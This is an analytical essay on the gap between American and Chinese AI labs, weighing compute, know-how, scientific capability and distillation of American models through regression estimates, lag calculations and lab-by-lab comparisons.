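The dates weaken some of the stronger claims. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so the 12.1 million exchanges in July came too late to contribute to it. Before late February, Anthropic had counted about 1.5 billion tokens for DeepSeek, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1. V4 must owe little to the exchanges Anthropic counted, though DeepSeek could have collected more from Claude unnoticed or relied on other American models.

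The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In an advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and a later model. But Grok 4 came out six months after R1, so it can't have helped with the original version of R1.

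In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that he gave no evidence. Fable had been available for less than seven weeks when K3 came out. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic described in September was by Z.ai, which gave up. In the one batch of Moonshot's traffic that Anthropic broke down by model, nearly all the requests went to the older Opus models. K3 probably learned more from Opus than from Fable.

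ByteDance could be a useful comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress. Anthropic's list of seven labs omits ByteDance, though it omits Tencent as well. If ByteDance's models keep up with those of the accused labs, distillation can't be essential. But ByteDance is much richer than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and more compute could make up for what it loses by not distilling.

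### The American response

Washington has so far issued many warnings but few penalties. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of companies that extract American models and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The next day Kratsios issued a memo promising to share intelligence with American labs (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He also wrote that copied models lack the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). The scores of the models distilled from R1 are consistent with that claim.

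In June the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, but the administration held back. Lawfare cites the wider trade relationship as an obstacle to such measures. After some American officials threatened sanctions in July, China told the United States to stop politicising technology and trade (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). By mid-October the US government had still not blacklisted any lab for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance for companies on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

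The labs' own defences have probably mattered more. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, blocks suspicious requests and asks some users to prove their identity.

### Whether learning from rivals can offset a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute has three ways to make up for it: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and training on their models' answers. Each closes the gap only to the extent that it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. The argument can be put as a formula:

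remaining gap = 10 / (i × c × d)

Here i, c and d are the advantages the poorer lab gets from inventing, copying and distilling. A value of 1 means both labs gain equally.

Epoch AI thinks i is about 1 or lower, since the richer labs can run more experiments. Copying helps somewhat more. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. The leaders can also copy from the poorer lab, which still has to run many experiments of its own. As a loose comparison, Epoch AI cites a study of companies in general, which found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%.

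Distillation is the strongest of the three. Qwen2.5 models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary Qwen2.5 models to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI distrusts such large gains on single tests and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's mini models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten.

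With illustrative values of i = 1, c = 1.2 and d = 4, the remaining gap is 10 / 4.8 ≈ 2.1. With the same i and c, d would have to be above 8 to close the gap.

Epoch AI has several doubts about its own case. Some of its evidence measures savings in data and some in parameters, and it's unclear how either translates into savings in compute. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Leading labs could reserve their best models for selected customers. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn the conclusion. The direction of copying is also uncertain. An analysis of characteristic words suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

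The argument is convincing about inventing and copying, where the richer labs benefit too. The estimate for distillation is much less certain, because Epoch AI made it before Anthropic reported Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 times the number Epoch AI had assumed for MiniMax. More answers do not necessarily produce proportionally better models, since 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's skill in mathematics. But a larger and more varied collection might transfer a wider range of skills than Epoch AI expected.

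The effect of better defences against distillation gives some idea of how much Chinese labs rely on it. Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing, smaller model. Moonshot, whose main worry is chips, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

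## How much of the gap each cause explains

American labs have more chips than Chinese labs, more experience with very large training runs and more methods that they keep secret. Because all three differences favour American labs, listing them can't show which one causes the gap. But the three explanations lead to different predictions, so each can be tested against evidence.

| If the gap comes from | One would expect | Evidence against it |
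|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chinese and American models with equal training compute to score about equally | Labs with plenty of chips that still fall behind |
| Scientific capability | Few original Chinese methods, and lower scores for equal compute | Foreign labs that adopt Chinese methods |
| Practical know-how | New labs to lag for years even with plenty of chips | Inexperienced teams that train good models with little compute |

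A shortage of scientific capability is the weakest of the three explanations. Nvidia, Microsoft and Mistral probably would not have adopted DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method if Chinese labs were bad at finding new methods. Judging the other two explanations requires estimating how much a model gains from compute and how long a lag a tenfold shortage of compute should cause.

### What 809 models show

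Three MIT researchers have made the most thorough attempt to separate the causes statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

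Here y is a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures methods that all labs share. The developer term shows how much better one company's models do than others of the same date and compute. The residual is whatever is specific to a single model.

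The estimate of β is 0.79, so a tenfold cut in compute lowers the log-odds by 0.79. For a model that scores 80%, that means

ln(0.80 / 0.20) − 0.79 ≈ 1.39 − 0.79 = 0.60

which is a score of about 64%. The loss may be smaller for the models that matter here. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, β is only 0.47, and the score would fall to about 71%.

Across all the models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. The developer's identity accounts for 14–18%, though the share reaches 34% in some samples limited to major companies. For the very best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

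The study's estimate that compute explains 80–90% of the difference comes from comparing the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so it does not show how much of the American lead compute explains. Those two models differed nearly 5,000-fold in estimated training compute, which makes almost any other cause look small. The compute gap between the two countries is only about tenfold. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An inefficient training method can therefore more than cancel out an American lab's compute advantage.

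The developer terms are more relevant to the gap between countries. They convert into efficiency with the formula

efficiency factor = 10^(developer term / β)

For DeepSeek the factor is 2.3, so it got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. The margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 8, so DeepSeek may have been no better than the small developers. By the same formula, the factor is about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 10 for OpenAI and 23 for 01.AI, another Chinese company. Most of these estimates are also imprecise, but if Chinese labs were generally less skilled, their factors should generally be lower than the American ones, and they are not.

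DeepSeek's factor is probably too low. Mertens and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times Epoch AI's estimate. They seem to have counted all of the model's parameters and not just the active ones. The error also affects a check in which they left out closed models and compared Llama 2 70B with V3. The score rose from 30% to 73%, or by 1.8 in log-odds, and they credited compute with 1.5 of it. With Epoch AI's figure, compute contributes

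0.79 × log₁₀(3.4 × 10²⁴ / 10^23.9) ≈ 0.5

or little more than a quarter of the rise.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). But even if GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute accounts for 2.2 points of its 2.5-point lead over Llama 2 in log-odds. Compute therefore explains most of how American labs reached the level of early 2025, but much less of how DeepSeek came close to it.

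The study counts only final training runs, so its developer term includes any benefit a lab gets from running more experiments. The term also includes the effect of distillation, which may help explain why Microsoft has a factor of about 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data (text that other models wrote) can add.

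Omitting reasoning models is more serious, because post-training became the main source of progress at OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company's pre-training results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

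### How much compute a lag is worth

A different approach starts from the lag itself. If training compute at the frontier grows by a factor g each year and compute efficiency by a factor e, then effective compute grows by g × e. A lab that is L months behind has a deficit of

deficit = (g × e)^(L / 12)

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects older estimates of e, which are around 3 or 4. With e = 3 and g between 4 and 5, effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year, so a seven-month lag is a four- to fivefold deficit, only about half of a tenfold compute gap.

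The newest figure for g is 5, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Recent estimates of e differ much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, but the main estimate measures savings in running models, not training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, which, unlike most estimates, includes post-training. The table uses g = 5 throughout.

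| Efficiency gain per year | Deficit for a 3-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag | Lag that a tenfold deficit would cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 10.9 months |
| 6 times (*Rosetta Stone*) | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 2.7 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 months |

If Chinese labs used their chips as well as American labs do, a tenfold compute gap would put them seven to eleven months behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, and the newest Chinese models probably trail by three to six months. The compute gap alone is therefore enough to explain the whole lag, but it doesn't explain why the lag isn't longer.

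This conclusion can be checked without an estimate of e. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks at three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and fits

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39. Two models that appear on both scales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, show that one unit equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's index. Ten times the compute is then worth about 9 points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 9 points take nearly eight months. The three families give different values of k, and with the lowest and highest the answer is about six and nine months.

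Some plausible inputs give a different result. Epoch AI's 80% range for e runs from 2 to 50. At 50, a seven-month lag is a 25-fold deficit, so a tenfold compute gap leaves a factor of 2.5 for Chinese labs' lack of skill to explain. Progress may also have sped up too recently for these estimates to reflect it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the preceding years. Each month of lag may therefore represent a larger deficit than it did in 2025. But a five-month lag would be a tenfold deficit only if effective compute grew by a factor of 10^(12/5), or about 250, each year, which is five times the growth factor in the last row of the table.

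Slower growth in compute would instead imply a longer lag. Training compute for OpenAI's flagships rose from an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 in 29 months, a factor of only 1.6 a year. At that rate compute takes longer to grow tenfold, so a tenfold gap should have left Chinese labs even further behind than the table suggests.

### Why the remainder is not a measure of skill

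American labs have ten times as much compute as Chinese labs, but a seven-month lag at Tadepalli's rate implies only a 4.4-fold gap in effective compute. Chinese labs must therefore be getting 10 / 4.4 ≈ 2.3 times as much out of each operation. The factor is 3.5 with a five-month lag, or 2.0 at Epoch AI's faster rate.

Distillation could explain all of Chinese labs' apparent 2.3-fold advantage in how much they get out of each operation. If it narrows the gap by a factor of 4, in line with Epoch AI's guess, then without it Chinese labs would get only 2.3 / 4 ≈ 0.6 times as much out of each operation as American labs do. The lag therefore doesn't show whether Chinese labs are better than American ones at using their chips, or somewhat worse but helped by distillation.

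Differences in data may also explain some of the gap. Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and argues that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 aren't different enough to explain a million-fold gain in efficiency. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Calculations of algorithmic progress may therefore overstate the skill of a lab that buys better data, or of one that gets some of the same data cheaply through distillation.

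Followers also have an easier task than leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk institute MIRI, tracks which model reached each level of capability with the least compute. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of about 60 a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought 60 was too high and 3 too low. For several of the capability levels, the factor is between 16 and 26 a year.

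DeepSeek's V4-Pro fits this pattern. It performed about as well as GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, came out eight months later and used about 6.8 times less training compute. That corresponds to

6.8^(12/8) ≈ 18 times a year

which is near the lower end of the catch-up range. DeepSeek thus did about as well as one would expect of a competent follower. OpenAI doesn't publish the compute for GPT-5, however, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate speculative.

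### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Comparing individual labs is a rougher but more direct test, because some labs have done well with few chips and others have done poorly with plenty. The figures below are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
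| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and hired researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established labs. Two years later, xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3. A newcomer can therefore reach the frontier quickly if it has enough chips. This counts against the idea that know-how takes many years to build up, but less than it might seem, because the researchers xAI hired already had experience.

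Grok 4 used a great deal of compute. GPT-5 came out a month later and did better with about an eighth of the training compute. If the relation between compute and capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* holds for these models, OpenAI got roughly 15 times as much out of each operation. That difference between two American companies is bigger than the tenfold compute gap between the United States and China. Alibaba's model, released in the same month as Grok 4, came within about two points of it with 1% of the compute.

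By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, well above Grok 4. Grok 4's developer, now called SpaceXAI, has since built the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. If it still trails Google, a lack of chips can hardly be the reason.

Meta is a harder case for both the compute and know-how explanations. It had money, chips and the experience of training Llama 3 on a very large cluster. But Llama 4 disappointed users when it came out in April 2025, and Meta reportedly discussed giving up Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. Knowing how to keep a large cluster running was evidently not enough, so the trouble must have been elsewhere, perhaps in the data, the design or the post-training.

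But Meta also needs chips to run its social networks and choose advertisements, and outsiders don't know how many the Llama team had. Meta responded by offering enormous sums to researchers from other labs, which suggests that it blamed people more than hardware. In April 2026 Epoch AI still thought it too early to judge the results. Even if later models were good, it would be difficult to tell whether the new researchers were the reason, because Meta kept buying chips while it was hiring.

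DeepSeek, by contrast, has few chips and a young staff mostly trained in China. Its updated V3 scored about two points less than Grok 3 with a hundredth of the training compute, and neither model reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's models are unusually good for the compute they use, which suggests that inexperience has not done serious damage. However, DeepSeek could build on other labs' discoveries and perhaps on their models' answers, and it has not had to manage a training run as large as Grok 3's.

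Two models in the table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used almost the same training compute and came out within two weeks of each other. Alibaba's model scored nearly six points higher. The margins of error overlap slightly, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model that anyone can download. Still, if China were behind in either science or know-how, Alibaba's model should have scored lower.

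Alibaba's model used a fourteenth as much compute as GPT-5. The *Rosetta Stone* relation predicts a gap of about 10 points, but the actual gap was 5. As with the estimate from the lag, the American advantage in compute is more than large enough to account for the difference in scores. This applies only to what benchmarks measure. Chinese models do worse on long tasks and on hacking than their overall scores suggest, and a better measure of those abilities might show a larger gap for the same difference in compute.

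### The case for science and for know-how

People who think American labs are better at science can point out that the Chinese techniques other labs have adopted are refinements, while the discoveries that changed every lab's work came from Google and OpenAI. If Chinese labs can refine methods but not start new lines of research, they will always reach major advances later than American labs, however many chips they get.

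However, such discoveries may themselves depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines how much more efficient language models have become since older recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as such a network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to large models, changes whose benefit grows with scale make up 88% of the total gain in efficiency, measured in logarithms. Most of it comes from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Labs limited to small tests could easily miss such ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the extrapolation goes to 10²³, so the 88% is far from certain.

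The strongest evidence that know-how matters comes from American labs that had chips and still failed to make progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and solved the problem only around March 2026, when its loss began to fall much faster. The flat pre-training results from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 are consistent with this account. If it is right, one of the richest labs in the world lost two years of pre-training progress to a problem that more chips could not fix. gw presents this as the simplest explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. OpenAI may also have put its chips into reinforcement learning because that gave better results at the time.

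Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, describes a similar pattern at Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, with the first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups and reached Anthropic a year later. Anthropic had reportedly reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks, so on this reading it took far longer to get the full benefit of the method than to understand it. Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that accelerated its research, in which case it is weak evidence about know-how in reinforcement learning.

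These cases make it very likely that know-how matters, but they don't show that it explains the gap between the two countries. If it did, Chinese labs would consistently do worse than American labs with the same compute, and at 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP they don't. Know-how could still hold them back at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, where no Chinese lab is known to have trained a model.

### Whether compute and know-how can be separated

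Some researchers would reject dividing the gap between causes, because labs get much of their know-how by running experiments, and experiments require chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this into a model of AI progress that includes training compute, experiment compute, and a multiplier for better algorithms. In the model, capability grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so a slowdown in compute slows all progress, not just growth in the size of the final training runs.

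Suppose a lab has a tenth of a rival's chips and trains models with a tenth of the compute. Because it runs fewer experiments, its methods are also only half as efficient, so its total deficit is a factor of 10 × 2 = 20. An analyst could correctly attribute the factor of 2 either to the lab's weaker know-how today or to the past chip shortage that caused it. A percentage for compute therefore means little unless the analyst states whether it includes the effects of past shortages.

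The measured deficits are mostly between twofold and tenfold, well below 20-fold. If experiments matter as much as in this example, Chinese labs must be compensating for much of their disadvantage by reading, hiring and distilling. That would explain why they appear so efficient even though they can test far fewer ideas of their own.

But the two causes can be partly separated. xAI and OpenAI both had enough chips for very large runs but used them with very different efficiency, so a lab's know-how doesn't depend only on how many chips it owns. The causes also work at different speeds. A Chinese lab that suddenly received ten times as many chips could train a much larger model within months, but it would need longer to run the experiments it had missed. Training compute would explain the part of the gap that closed with the first large model. The part that took years to close would be due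 to know-how that the lab could have gained earlier with more chips.
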